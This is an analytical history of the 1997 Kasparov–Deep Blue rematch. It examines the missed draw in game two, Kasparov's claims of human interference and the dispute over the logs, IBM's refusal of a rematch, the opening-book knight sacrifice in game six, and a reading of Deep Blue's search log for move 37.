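In 1997 people generally described the draw as a simple perpetual check. But White can probably avoid the checks with 47.Qd7+, which neither Keene nor the Independent's columns mention. After 47...Re7 48.Qc6 Qxe4, Black has won back the bishop and material is level. White then plays 49.d6. The pawn attacks Black's rook, and its move from d5 opens the diagonal between the queens, so White threatens to take the queen or the rook.

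Black can escape this with 49...Qd3+ 50.Kg1 Re8, but White still has a dangerous pawn on d6 and can play 51.Ra1 to protect the king. In the 2009 discussion, one participant ran the chess program Rybka 3 on the final position for ten hours. It settled on 45...Qe3 within seconds and eventually predicted this whole line. Its last score put White ahead by 0.77 of a pawn, an advantage but well short of a clear win.

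Uri Blass, another participant, concluded that humans and programs could not demonstrate a forced draw. He suspected that the programs that reported a draw were just counting level material as equality. He offered to play White against Hyatt in a correspondence game, though he admitted he was not sure of winning. Hyatt replied that at least two programs had found the draw after nearly 24 hours of calculation.

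The argument started again in 2017, after *Deep Thinking* came out. One reader mistakenly thought Kasparov now believed that the final position was lost. Kasparov had written that after 45.Ra6 "it was all over", but he was describing how he felt during the game. Leto posted extracts showing that Kasparov calls the position a draw a few pages later.

By then the participants had much stronger programs. Using Stockfish 8, MikeGL found that Black could improve on the critical line with 49...Qb1+ 50.Kf2 Qxf5+, which saves the queen and wins a pawn with check. Black then plays 51...Rd7 to stop the d-pawn. Stockfish scored the position at 0.00, a predicted draw. Another participant, who had never been fully convinced of the draw, went through the older line with 49...Qd3+ and decided that Black could hold there too.

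One participant, Lyudmil Tsvetkov, insisted that White won in every variation. He offered a rook endgame as proof, but the chess teacher Rodolfo Leoni ran it through a version of Stockfish, which still scored it at 0.00 after searching 58 plies. Ed Schröder, who wrote the chess program Rebel, also thought that 45...Qe3 drew.

The draw has not been proven mathematically, because the final position has twenty pieces and pawns, far too many for the databases that solve simple endgames. But many attempts to refute it have failed, and the stronger programs of 2017 defended the position more easily than Rybka had. Kasparov could very probably have drawn, though a series of checks would not have been enough. Against White's best play, he would have had to find several precise moves while tired.

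If the position was a draw, Deep Blue had thrown away a winning advantage in the last two moves. *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, a forum post that uses a chess program to estimate the cost of each mistake, suggests where it went:

| Position | Score for White |
|---|---|
| If White plays 44.Kh1 | +2.20 |
| After 44.Kf1 | +1.57 |
| After 44...Rb8 | +1.64 |
| After 45.Ra6 | −0.10 |

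On these figures, 45.Ra6 was the serious mistake and the king move was a fairly minor one, although the king move is usually blamed because it left the king open to checks. White could still have kept a large advantage with 45.Qd7+, the move Schröder recommended.

Schaeffer and Plaat attribute Deep Blue's mistake to its search horizon, since the draw lay slightly too deep for it to find. Blass thought this explanation was too generous to the program. He argued that a program can avoid a draw without seeing it, as long as it scores another move higher. He guessed that Deep Blue let Black give up a bishop because it overvalued the piece against several pawns. Hyatt replied that programs did not understand the position at all and that their choice of king move was luck. The search and evaluation explanations are compatible, since a better evaluation would have mattered most in a position that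 the search could not resolve.

### Why Kasparov resigned

Kasparov writes in *Deep Thinking* that he considered giving up his bishop for checks, but that it "looked hopeless". He doesn't claim to have calculated the line to the end, and he gives a reason for not bothering: "If computers are good at anything, it's seeing long sequences of checks". After Deep Blue had played so powerfully, he found it inconceivable that it would let him chase its king to a draw when it had passed up simple ways to prevent this.

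This was over-attribution again, and it did more damage than in game one. Kasparov assumed that Deep Blue had calculated the checks and found them harmless, and he relied on that assumption instead of calculating them himself. The assumption was partly reasonable, since Deep Blue did search forcing lines especially deeply. But the drawing line also depends on 46...Re8 and, in some variations, ...h5, neither of which gives check. Quiet moves like these could put a draw beyond the machine's search horizon.

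At the news conference after game six, Kasparov said he had resigned game two because the machine had played so well that he thought it would have ruled out a perpetual check. He gave the same explanation twenty years later in *Deep Thinking*, so he did not invent it for the book, even though respect for a brilliant opponent is a more flattering reason to resign than a miscalculation.

He had other reasons too. He describes nearly four hours of torment in a passive position he despised, and says it felt physically painful to keep looking at the board. He wanted to keep some dignity and save his energy for the next game, and he was already wondering how the machine from game one could have played like this. Any of these might lead a tired player to resign too early. The Independent's sceptical columnist thought he was simply too demoralised to see the draw.

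Kasparov says he is sure he would never have resigned the same position against a human. Nobody can test that, but it suggests that he gave his trust in the machine more weight than his exhaustion, since a human opponent could have exhausted him too. Most likely, he was worn out and wanted to stop, and his belief about computers made resigning seem justified.

MikeGL goes further and reconstructs Kasparov's reasoning from the king move: Deep Blue did not hide its king in the corner, so it must have known there was no perpetual check. This fits Kasparov's remark about simple ways to prevent the draw. However, Kasparov also writes that he "barely even noticed" where the king went, so he may have drawn the inference about 44.Kf1 only afterwards, when he knew what the move had allowed.

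At lunch the next day, Kasparov asked his team how Deep Blue could have missed something so simple after choosing 37.Be4 and playing "like God". Schaeffer and Plaat point out that he had missed it too, so it may not have been so simple. During the game, the quality of 37.Be4 had persuaded him that 45.Ra6 must be sound. Once he knew that 45.Ra6 was a mistake, he began to doubt that the same machine could have found 37.Be4.

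## The accusation that a human had chosen the moves

Kasparov first voiced his doubts about game two publicly on May 6, when he spoke to the audience after game three. Over the next two weeks he suggested several times that a person had chosen some of Deep Blue's moves, usually through comparisons, questions and demands for records. He came closest to saying it outright in a newspaper interview five days after the match.

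The rules did let people make one kind of decision for the machine during a game, which was how to handle draws. Campbell told Spicer that the team had arranged this before the match. On its own, Deep Blue would have refused a draw whenever it scored its position as winning, even in endings that grandmasters know to be drawn, and a game could have gone on for hours. AP's *Man and machine chess rematch even* reports that game three ended when Kasparov offered a draw after his 48th move and Deep Blue accepted immediately. Hartston (1997), in *Kasparov gets the blues in half-time draw*, says more accurately that the team accepted. Kasparov suspected that people had done far more than handle draws.

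### What Kasparov said during the match

*Deep Blue wins in final game of match*, Fine's report for MSNBC, traces the first hints of the accusation to game two. Kasparov said there was something "very human" about the machine's strategy and wanted to see the printouts of its calculations.

Kasparov made his best-known remark after drawing game three, when he talked about game two instead. Schaeffer and Plaat report that he kept repeating that he "knew" how computers played. Someone asked whether he suspected human intervention at the critical moments. According to Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, he answered that it reminded him of the goal Maradona scored against England in 1986: "He said it was the hand of God."

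Diego Maradona, Argentina's captain, had punched the ball into the net in a World Cup match, and the goal stood because the referee missed the foul. Kasparov was therefore comparing Deep Blue's play to a foul, committed by a human hand, that the officials had missed. He did not say that anyone had cheated, but it is hard to see what else he meant by the comparison. The meaning changed when journalists left Maradona out. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* reports only that Kasparov attributed a move to "the hand of God", and it makes the accusation sound like awe by giving this as an example of how he talked about the machine's "magic".

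The IBM team took it as an accusation. Campbell admitted he was livid, and Schaeffer and Plaat write that the suggestion of cheating dominated the next day's reporting.

After game five, on May 10, Kasparov stayed behind in the playing room to protest. Chabris then quotes him as saying that he was afraid of Deep Blue because it "makes decisions that still cannot be made by any computer". Taken literally, this means that a computer was not making the decisions. But a hidden grandmaster should not have frightened Kasparov much, since he had spent twelve years as world champion beating grandmasters. He seems to have wavered between suspecting a human helper and believing that the machine was far beyond anything he knew.

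According to Fine, *The New York Times* reported on the day of game six that IBM had hired more grandmasters for the final week and had denied doing so. Kasparov said afterwards, half-joking, that there might be more players "on the bench" who were too shy to show up. The rules allowed grandmasters to help between games, but if IBM had hidden some of its advisers, it was easier to imagine that it was hiding something worse.

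### What he said afterwards

At the news conference after game six, someone asked Kasparov whether he was accusing IBM of cheating. He replied, "I have no idea what's happening behind the curtain," and added that it might have been an outstanding accomplishment by the computer (Weber, 1997, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*). Patrick Wolff, a grandmaster and former American champion, told Weber that Kasparov was terrified of losing an honest competition and had given himself an excuse.

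Kasparov made the accusation most plainly on Friday, May 16, in an interview for *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters*, though even then he left open another explanation. He said he had met something he couldn't explain, and added, "I have to imagine human interference, or I want to see an explanation."

His own computer adviser, Friedel, preferred that second possibility. He told the same newspaper that Fritz had reproduced 80 percent of Deep Blue's moves within a minute or so, and most of the others after six or eight hours. It never found about 1 percent, even when he and Kasparov gave it substantial clues. Friedel thought those few moves came from Deep Blue's programming, which he wanted to understand and to have for Fritz, though someone looking for a human helper could have pointed to them as evidence.

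Kasparov's essay in *Time*, dated May 26, contains no accusation, though he called game two an enigma that he had never solved. He praised the machine's "very human sense of danger," which a suspicious reader could take as another hint because, by Fine's account, he had used "very human" as a complaint three weeks earlier. But he also talked of a Nobel Prize and asked IBM to publish its methods, which would be strange if he was sure that a grandmaster had picked the moves. He may have become less certain, or just more careful in print.

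Kasparov was more specific in *Game Over: Kasparov and the Machine*, Vikram Jayanti's 2003 documentary. Hoekenga writes that Kasparov described how a human might have helped Deep Blue, and said that he had played right into IBM's hands. His agent, Owen Williams, said Kasparov had not realised at the outset that IBM was trying to "kill him at all costs". The film keeps returning to the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Several reviewers complained that the film made its accusations without evidence, and Kasparov's description of a possible method does not show that anyone cheated.

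By December 2016 Kasparov had changed his mind about much of this. He told the podcast host Sam Harris that he had gone over the games with modern chess programs while writing *Deep Thinking*. He now respected the Deep Blue team more, and thought less of both his own play and the machine's. He made clear that he still did not admire IBM.

The book came out in 2017. The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* quotes his recollection that he was "in shock, exhausted, and bitter" at the final press conference. In the book, he admitted that 37.Be4 was not as superior as everyone had believed. This considerably weakened his old argument, which had depended on the move being too good for a computer.

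### The argument and the programmers' reply

Kasparov's argument combined a move that seemed too good for Deep Blue with a mistake that seemed too bad for it. He thought a computer would have gone after the pawns, and that only the top players in the world could have found 37.Be4. Yet his opponent then missed what he called an easy draw. *A Letter from Gary Kasparov* (1997), a column published that June, includes his question of how a machine that could see 20 plies ahead could miss a perpetual check. He left his listeners to infer that one player could not have done both, so a strong human must have chosen move 37 and the machine must have played alone at the end.

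Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation was obvious to anyone who wrote chess programs. By their account, Deep Blue at first ranked the queen move highest because it won material. After a much longer search than usual, it found that Kasparov would get a lot in return, so the queen move's score dropped and Deep Blue chose 37.Be4 instead. Those consequences were within the search horizon, but the perpetual check was a few plies beyond it. The same search method could therefore have produced both the good move and the bad one.

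The 20-ply figure made the missed draw look stranger than it was, because Deep Blue searched every line to only about 12 plies. Even in the simplest drawing line, no position repeats until the 14th ply, counting 45.Ra6 as the first, and White's better defences take longer. Selective extensions might have carried the search that far, but they weren't guaranteed to.

The missed draw can't show whether a human or a machine was playing, because Kasparov, the watching grandmasters and a computer all missed it.

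It is also doubtful that a human helper would have needed to be a top player to find 37.Be4. Frits Fritschy, a reader who commented on Albert Silver's article about the move, thought that most reasonably strong players would find it completely natural, because Black's pawn advance to e4 looks so threatening. But if he is right, the move is also less remarkable for a program to find, since the machine's trainers knew about such threats too.

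Another reader thought the accusation was absurd because no grandmaster could beat Kasparov by picking moves for a machine. Fritschy replied that a helper would only have to watch the machine's candidate moves and push it towards one of them, not outplay Kasparov, and Fritschy did the same when analysing with a chess program. This is a good reply, since a weaker player can still add something to a strong program in positions it evaluates badly. Fritschy still thought IBM had probably not cheated, because it already had its publicity and could have tried again the next year if it lost, and anyone involved could have made money by exposing the fraud.

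IBM's team said Deep Blue played game two in a human style because a human, Benjamin, had taught it to. Benjamin had noticed in training games that when Deep Blue could exchange pawns to open a file for a rook, it always did so too early. He wanted the program to treat the rook as already well placed, so that it could delay the exchange. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalls Joe Hoane fetching him to watch Benjamin demonstrate the idea, which led to the new chip giving credit for rooks on files that might soon open.

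Hsu says Kasparov had to defend as long as Deep Blue kept the a-file closed in game two, and that this drained him psychologically. So a grandmaster's judgement probably did shape the game, but the team had built that judgement into the hardware months earlier. Tan, the project's manager, said Kasparov had prepared for a computer, "but we programmed it to play like a grandmaster".

### Who saw the logs, and when

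Kasparov asked for the printouts during the match, and the IBM team refused. According to Hoekenga, Benjamin's reason was that nobody would expect a human player, in the middle of a match, to reveal every variation he had considered. The objection was fair, because Kasparov could have learned from the logs how Deep Blue scored particular positions and steered later games towards the ones it misjudged.

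Fine reports that the IBM programmers agreed to seal each day's printouts but did not promise that Kasparov would ever see them. According to Chabris, Kasparov demanded after game five that the arbiter seal the logs so that he could examine them after the match. The request was sensible because sealing the logs would have protected IBM's secrets during the match and made it hard for anyone to alter the record afterwards. At the final press conference, Tan said that the logs would soon appear in appropriate journals.

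People who believe IBM cheated often say that Kasparov never got to see the logs. Benjamin rejected this claim in February 2015, in comments under Albert Silver's article, and the other accounts mostly support him.

| Account | Date | What it says about the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Weber | May 12, 1997 | At the press conference, Kasparov complained that IBM resisted showing him the printouts. |
| Chabris | May 1997 | Kasparov received the log of game two after the match. His spokesman said it lacked the information they needed. |
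| Kasparov, in *Time* | May 26, 1997 | He had still not received "the complete printouts" he had requested. |
| Hoekenga | 2007 | IBM gave him the printouts the day after the match. He objected that they showed the lines Deep Blue considered but not why it chose one. |
| Benjamin | 2015 | Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match and never claimed otherwise. |

These accounts are consistent if IBM gave Kasparov the log of game two soon after the match and held back at least some of the others. In that case, Benjamin is right about the important point, because Kasparov had the log of the disputed game before his essay appeared. The essay's complaint is accurate only because of the word "complete", and many readers must have thought that he had seen none of the logs.

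Benjamin also called the logs "a total non-issue", which goes too far. Kasparov's spokesman had said publicly that the game-two log did not settle the matter, and outsiders could not judge whether he was right. IBM eventually put the logs on its website. Benjamin concedes that it was slow to do so, which he attributed to the company's belief that only conspiracy theorists cared.

The delay still fed suspicion in 2015, when some of the readers arguing with Benjamin believed that IBM had never released the logs, and one thought the company had shredded them. Benjamin told them that the logs show each move as the machine's preferred choice just before it was played. A reader called Deep_Port replied that IBM could have added that information before printing the logs. There is no sign that anyone did, but the logs alone cannot rule it out because IBM held them for so long.

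The match officials found no wrongdoing. Chabris writes that the appeals committee and almost all independent observers considered the allegations unfounded. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had a point about the arrangements, because IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor, so it was paying all the impartial people involved. They did not doubt the officials' integrity, and they noted that the same arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won.

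### The rematch that never took place

Kasparov used *Time* to challenge IBM to a third match of ten games over twenty days, with an independent organiser and all the prize money going to the winner. Tan had said at the final press conference that IBM would consider playing again. A week later the team, offended by the talk of human interference, would not commit to another match. Hoane said that "there are a lot of great chess players".

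IBM ended the project in September. A spokeswoman, Melinda McMullen, told Reuters on September 23 that IBM's scientists wanted to move on to "other grand challenges", according to *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue*, a page on a chess-history website. In *Blue funk*, Keene (1997) quotes another official explanation, that IBM had climbed Mount Everest and it was time to move on. Kasparov was furious. He compared IBM to an investor who takes his profits and runs, and said the decision showed that its talk of a scientific experiment was false.

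People on IBM's side have given different reasons for the refusal. Hoekenga reports Hsu's account that the company was open to a rematch until Kasparov's insinuations made it less interested. Benjamin said that IBM had nothing to gain from another match. Both could be true. If Hsu is right, Kasparov's accusation helped prevent the rematch he wanted.

Some of Kasparov's supporters see the refusal as a sign that IBM had something to hide. Keene's account suggests a simpler motive. By his figures, IBM had gained $200 million worth of publicity for a prize fund of $1.1 million, and a defeat in a third match would have undermined that publicity. Keene had predicted straight after the match that IBM would withdraw, and had bet several magnums of champagne on it. An honest company would also have wanted to protect its publicity, so the refusal is very weak evidence that anyone cheated.

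The machine's retirement has also fed suspicion. IBM announced that it was finished with chess more than four months after the match, but people often say that it dismantled Deep Blue immediately, which is partly why the retirement seems suspicious. Keene reported in October that the computer had new work analysing data on finance, investment and medicine. It could do this because it was a standard IBM supercomputer with special chess chips added. IBM eventually took the machine apart, and its two cabinets are now in museums. Benjamin's explanation is that the company wanted to use expensive equipment for something else.

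Deep_Port raised the better objection that IBM could have set up the disputed positions in public and let Deep Blue try to find the moves again. That would have been easy and would probably have convinced many people. The test would have been imperfect, because Deep Blue did not always repeat its choices. A failure to find 37.Be4 again would not have shown that a human had chosen it in May.

Hsu later tried to arrange a rematch himself. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), a newspaper chess column, summarises an open letter that Hsu published that January. After leaving IBM, Hsu had spent what he called a small personal fortune on the rights to the chess chip. Officially he planned to sell the chip, but his real purpose was to answer Kasparov's challenge.

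Late in 1999 Hsu wrote to Owen Williams to ask whether Kasparov was serious and would put his world title at stake. Williams immediately ruled out a title match, which Hsu did not mind, and was noncommittal about the rest. After a long exchange of e-mails, Hsu asked whether he could assume that Kasparov was no longer interested. Williams replied that "Gary does not want to be involved in any way".

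This is only Hsu's side. He admitted that he did not know Kasparov's reasons and might have offended him somehow. A new match would have tested a new machine, so it could not have shown who chose the moves in 1997. By 2005 Hsu considered the matter "a done deal". Kasparov and Kramnik had by then failed to beat programs running on ordinary PCs, and Hsu thought the press would no longer find another match very interesting.

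## Game six: the knight sacrifice Kasparov did not expect

The match was level before game six, which Kasparov lost in about an hour. On move 7 he allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight for a pawn, and he has since said he believed it would never do so. He had misjudged the machine again, this time mainly by being wrong about what its builders had stored in it.

### The trap

Deep Blue opened with 1.e4 as White. Kasparov answered with the Caro-Kann Defence (1...c6 2.d4 d5), a solid opening that he rarely played as Black. In *1997 Rematch*, his notes on the game, Seirawan calls this a great disappointment because he had hoped for the sharper Sicilian Defence, which Kasparov played so well.

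The next moves were 3.Nc3 dxe4 4.Nxe4 Nd7 5.Ng5 Ngf6 6.Bd3 e6 7.N1f3, all standard. Black normally continues 7...Bd6 and only later plays ...h6 to chase away the knight on g5, but Kasparov played 7...h6.

Kasparov's 7...h6 works well if the knight retreats. Seirawan gives 8.Ne4 Nxe4 9.Bxe4 Nf6 10.Bd3 c5 and considers Black fine. Black's bishop can go straight from f8 to c5, whereas in the usual line it has already moved to d6.

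Deep Blue sacrificed the knight instead of retreating it, playing 8.Nxe6 to capture a pawn protected by Black's f-pawn. Once the f-pawn recaptures, White's bishop can check from g6 and drive the king in among its own pieces. If Black had moved his bishop to d6 earlier, the king could have escaped to f8, and the bishop would have guarded f4, a square White needs for the attack.

Kasparov replied 8...Qe7, pinning the knight against White's king. Deep Blue castled, which ended the pin and set a trap, since 9...Qxe6 would lose the queen to 10.Re1. The game went on 9...fxe6 10.Bg6+ Kd8 11.Bf4, reaching this position:

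| Side | King | Queen | Rooks | Bishops | Knights | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (Deep Blue) | g1 | d1 | a1, f1 | f4, g6 | f3 | a2, b2, c2, d4, f2, g2, h2 |
| Black (Kasparov) | d8 | e7 | a8, h8 | c8, f8 | d7, f6 | a7, b7, c6, e6, g7, h6 |

Black has an extra knight and White an extra pawn. In return, White has plenty of time to attack Black's king. The king cannot move, because White's bishops cover c7 and e8 and Black's own pieces fill the other squares. Neither of Black's bishops can move. White will put a rook on e1, facing the pawn on e6 and the queen behind it.

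Grandmasters disagreed about how bad 7...h6 was. Keene compared it to allowing Fool's Mate, the quickest checkmate in chess. Seirawan, who played the Caro-Kann himself, thought 7...h6 dubious but playable, and considered 8...Qe7 the real mistake. White had won every game in his database with 8...Qe7. He recommended taking the knight with 8...fxe6 9.Bg6+ Ke7 10.O-O Qc7 11.Re1 Kd8, which gives Black a miserable position but keeps the extra piece and some hope. Keene thought taking the knight at once left Black's pieces even more congested.

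Kasparov's 11...b5 was a new move, meant to stop White's c-pawn from advancing and to secure d5 for a knight, but it gave White a target. Deep Blue attacked the pawn with 12.a4, opened the a-file, and won the queen for a rook and a bishop with 17.Bf5. Kasparov resigned after 19.c4. He had a rook, a bishop and a knight for a queen and a pawn, which is roughly equal by the usual count, but his king was in great danger. Seirawan thought White was better but that the resignation was premature. Kasparov told Doggers that he knew the game was over when he saw 8.Nxe6, and wanted to finish as soon as possible.

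### Why he might have expected a retreat

Peterson (2018), in *What is Garry up to?*, quotes Kasparov's explanation from a video for *The New Yorker*. Kasparov said he knew that 7...h6 could provoke a very strong sacrifice, but that machines "don't sacrifice a piece for a pawn without having a concrete outcome in sight". He therefore expected the knight to go back to e4.

This fits the materialism that Müller and Schaeffer describe in most programs of the period. A knight is worth about three pawns, so 8.Nxe6 leaves White about two pawns down once Black recaptures. A program that saw no forced way to regain the material would play the move only if it valued the danger to Black's king at more than that.

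After the sacrifice, White also had to keep up the attack for many moves while behind in material, and the programs Kasparov knew did this badly. Programmers had even barred some of them from playing 8.Nxe6 because they lost with it too easily.

### A slip or a gamble?

Kasparov must have known the line. Keene points out that *Batsford Chess Openings*, the reference book he and Kasparov published in 1989, condemned 7...h6. Kasparov had also played this variation as White, including in a 1994 game in which Gata Kamsky chose the correct 7...Bd6.

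Schaeffer and Plaat, writing soon after the match, thought Kasparov had accidentally reversed two moves, playing ...h6 before ...Bd6. They relied mainly on his look of horror when he realised what he had done. Seirawan, who was commentating, reached the same conclusion. He writes that when Deep Blue took the pawn, Kasparov looked as if lightning had struck him, then put his head in his hands and banged down his next move.

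Kasparov's horror is weak evidence for a slip, though, because a player who had deliberately bet on a retreat would be just as horrified to see the sacrifice. Seirawan also admits that the commentators first told the audience that Kasparov had prepared 11...b5 and was shaking his head for show.

Schaeffer and Plaat considered one alternative, that Kasparov had entered the line on purpose because he had found a refutation of the sacrifice. They thought this unlikely, and the rest of the game supports their view. But they did not discuss whether he expected Deep Blue to avoid the sacrifice, in which case he would not have needed a refutation.

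Hsu made a similar suggestion in *Behind Deep Blue*. He thought 7...h6 might have been a deliberate anti-computer move, and that Kasparov expected Deep Blue either to retreat and lose time or to sacrifice the knight and then struggle. Kasparov later gave a narrower account, saying he expected the retreat. In the interview with Doggers, he said, "I just believed it would never take on e6."

He also told Doggers that the idea came from a commercial chess program his team had looked at on Friedel's advice. In this position, the program moved its knight back to e4. Kasparov could not remember the program's name, but Doggers had a statement from the international master Malcolm Pein that may identify it. Pein said the team was convinced that Deep Blue took its opening moves from ChessGenius, a popular program by Richard Lang, and asked him to buy a copy. Pein told them he was completely certain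 this was wrong, but bought a copy anyway.

A deliberate gamble is the more likely explanation. Hsu proposed it in 2002, long before these interviews, and had no obvious reason to protect Kasparov's reputation. Pein does not mention 7...h6, but he independently confirms that the team was using a commercial program to predict Deep Blue's openings. Kasparov has a motive to prefer this explanation, since a calculated risk is less embarrassing than a beginner's mix-up. But he also told Doggers that he still does not understand why he chose the line, even if the knight had retreated.

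Fatigue and low morale may explain why he took such a bad risk. He had played a hard game the day before, and Seirawan reports that he told his trainers afterward that the match was over. But exhaustion could also have caused a slip, so it is consistent with both explanations. At the press conference after game six, he said that the best player in the world had cracked under pressure and that he could have resigned after 8.Nxe6, but he did not explain why he had allowed the move.

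### A move from the opening book

Kasparov's prediction could be right only if the sacrifice was missing from Deep Blue's opening book and Deep Blue would reject it when calculating for itself. In the *New Yorker* video, he said he had assumed that the grandmasters who prepared the book had left it out. When Deep Blue took the pawn immediately, he concluded that they had included the sacrifice.

This was a good inference from the speed of the move rather than its quality, and it agrees with the IBM team's account. According to Doggers, Hsu and Benjamin both said that 8.Nxe6 had been in the opening book for weeks before the game.

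The weakest part of Kasparov's plan was his assumption that the book would omit the sacrifice. Grandmasters had known the idea for years. Keene cites a 1987 game in which Murray Chandler played it against Robert Hübner and won in 27 moves. Amateurs knew it too. Shapland (2022), in *Kasparov's ruin*, describes winning with the same idea in a Sheffield league game in February 1997, three months before Kasparov allowed it. A grandmaster preparing White's side of this variation would have been careless to leave the sacrifice out of the book.

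Because Deep Blue played 8.Nxe6 from its opening book, the move does not show what its search would have chosen. The machine might have found the sacrifice, or it might have moved the knight back to e4, as Kasparov expected. His general view of computers could have been correct even though his prediction was wrong. Modern programs choose 8.Nxe6 without an opening book, but they evaluate positions far better than Deep Blue did.

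Seirawan mentions that Deep Blue's evaluation favoured White by move 10. This also does not settle whether the program could have found the knight sacrifice itself, because a program can evaluate a position favourably after a sacrifice without being able to find the sacrifice, and Kasparov had by then played 8...Qe7, which Seirawan considered a serious mistake.

Deep Blue's play after 11...b5 is better evidence of its own ability, since there were no earlier games with that move to copy. Seirawan thought Kasparov should have played 11...a5 instead and tempted the machine to win material. He expected it to take the queen for a rook and a bishop as soon as it could, which would have relieved the pressure on Black. He admitted he could not guarantee this.

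Deep Blue did make that trade in the actual game, but it could have done so at move 15. It first exchanged pawns to open the a-file for its rook and moved its queen to d3. This doesn't refute Seirawan's suggestion, because he had a different position in mind, but it is some reason to doubt that Deep Blue would have taken the queen at the first opportunity.

### Was the move added that morning?

In a 2009 interview with the magazine *New in Chess*, the Spanish grandmaster Miguel Illescas, who had advised the Deep Blue team, started a dispute over when the team had prepared this variation. According to *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'* (The Chess Connoisseur, 2009), he said they had worked on it on the morning of the last game. Kasparov wrote to *New in Chess* that Illescas's comments justified his doubts about IBM, even if they did not entirely vindicate them. He could not believe that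 the team had happened to prepare both of the unfamiliar variations in which he lost.

He repeated the point in a talk at Google the next year. ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* (2010) quotes him describing the game-six opening as one he "had never played before ... and never played after". He asked Doggers why anyone would analyse it that morning without foreknowledge. He also told Doggers that, according to Illescas's book, IBM had replaced the guard beside his rest room with a Russian speaker who could follow his conversations with his coach, Dokhoian. If IBM did this, it was a serious breach of trust, but it would not show that anyone overheard a plan to play 7...h6.

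Doggers wrote to Illescas about the conflicting dates. Illescas replied that he agreed with Benjamin, who "knew better about the Caro–Kann". Doggers put this to Kasparov, who was not persuaded and pointed out that the original statement was still there. Other versions have also spread, including Shapland's unsourced claim that the programmers added the line the day before the game.

Benjamin was the book's main author, so he was the person most likely to know, and Hsu agrees with him. But both had an interest in defending IBM, and Illescas's first statement deserves some weight because it went against that interest. The accounts need not conflict, since the team could have stored 8.Nxe6 weeks earlier and reviewed the variation on the last morning. That is the most likely sequence, although the evidence for it is people's memories rather than a dated copy of the book.

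The team also had an ordinary reason to study the Caro-Kann. Deep Blue opened with 1.e4 in all three of its games with White, so its book had to cover Black's main replies. In game four, four days earlier, Kasparov had answered 1.e4 with 1...c6, the first move of the Caro-Kann, before leaving that defence with 2...d6, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that the Caro-Kann was another of Karpov's favourites. After game two, an adviser could reasonably have looked at Karpov's other defences.

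People therefore did choose 8.Nxe6, but they chose it in advance, in case this position arose. Grandmasters memorise opening moves for the same purpose. The rules allowed changes between games, so the team could have added the sacrifice even on the morning of the game. A stored opening move does not support Kasparov's suspicion that someone interfered during game two.

Kasparov told Doggers that Illescas also recalled the team having strict orders to offer a draw at move 20. Kasparov thought IBM wanted to avoid repeating its mistake in game five of the 1996 match, when it turned down his draw offer in an equal position and then lost. If IBM had expected him to play a losing opening, it would have had little reason to plan a draw offer.

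## What Deep Blue's logs and later chess programs show about moves 36 and 37

Deep Blue had to calculate its 36th and 37th moves in game two, unlike the knight sacrifice in game six, which it played from its opening book. It logged both searches, and chess programmers have spent years testing other programs on the two positions. The logs and tests suggest that Deep Blue found the moves itself, though the evidence is stronger for move 37 than for move 36.

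### Reading the log of move 37

Hyatt posted the last part of the log for move 37 in the forum discussion of the game-one bug. One entry begins `10(6) #[Qb6](55)` and ends with `55 T=33`. The 10 is the search depth in plies, Qb6 is the move Deep Blue ranked first at that depth, 55 is its score in hundredths of a pawn, and T=33 means 33 seconds had passed. The machine printed a # each time it started searching another of White's legal moves, mainly to show that it was still running.

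Under each entry is the principal variation, in the machine's own notation. White's pieces have small letters and Black's have capitals, and each move gives the starting square and the destination. An extra letter at the end stands for a captured piece. So `qf2b6` moves White's queen from f2 to b6, and in `Ra8a2r` Black's rook on a8 takes White's rook on a2. In ordinary notation, the entries come to this:

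| Depth | Seconds | Scores | Start of the expected line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | Qb6 +0.53 | 37.Qb6 Rxa2 38.Rxa2 Bc7 39.Qe6+ Kh8 40.Be4 Ra8 |
| 10 | 33 | Qb6 +0.55 | 37.Qb6 Rxa2 38.Rxa2 Bc7 39.Qe6+ Kh8 40.Be4 Qf8 |
| 11 | 182 | Qb6 +0.32, then Be4 +0.37 | 37.Be4 Rcb8 38.g3 Qd8 39.Ra6 |
| 12 (unfinished) | 199 | Be4 +0.37 | 37.Be4 Rcb8 38.g3 Qd8 39.Kg2 |

For the first half-minute Deep Blue's preferred move was 37.Qb6, as everyone expected of a computer. But neither of its first two lines includes the capture of a pawn, and a score of +0.55 is well short of a pawn's value. So at these depths Deep Blue had not found an extra pawn that it then declined. Both lines also include Be4 three moves later, so Deep Blue was choosing whether to move the queen before putting its bishop on e4.

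At depth 11, the score of Qb6 dropped from 55 to 32. This 23-point drop, a fail low, was well over the 15 points that Campbell and colleagues say was enough to prolong a search. Deep Blue then searched White's other moves and found that Be4 scored 37. None of the remaining moves scored higher, and Deep Blue finished the depth after 182 seconds. It had just started depth 12 when its time ran out at 199 seconds, and it played Be4.

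The move that Kasparov thought no computer could choose had therefore won by a twentieth of a pawn.

The log doesn't show why the score of Qb6 fell, because the machine printed the new score without the moves behind it. Hyatt's program, Crafty, suggests a likely reason. Its main line at first was also 37.Qb6 Rxa2 38.Rxa2 Bc7 39.Qe6+, which it scored at +1.13. One ply deeper, it found a better defence for Black, 38...Ra8. This leaves the bishop on d6 where White's queen can take it, but attacks White's undefended rook on a2, so if White takes the bishop, Black takes the rook. The score of Qb6 fell to +0.51, and after 29 seconds Crafty switched to Be4, at +0.70. Deep Blue's earlier line also depended on 38...Bc7, so it probably found the same defence.

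Hyatt concluded that Kasparov had been wrong about the tactics, since 37.Qb6 does not win a pawn by force. That explains why a program would abandon the queen move, but it doesn't fully explain why it would then choose Be4 over more than thirty other moves, most of which also lose nothing immediately. To choose Be4, Deep Blue needed an evaluation that gave White credit for the resulting position, and its builders had spent most of the previous year improving the evaluation.

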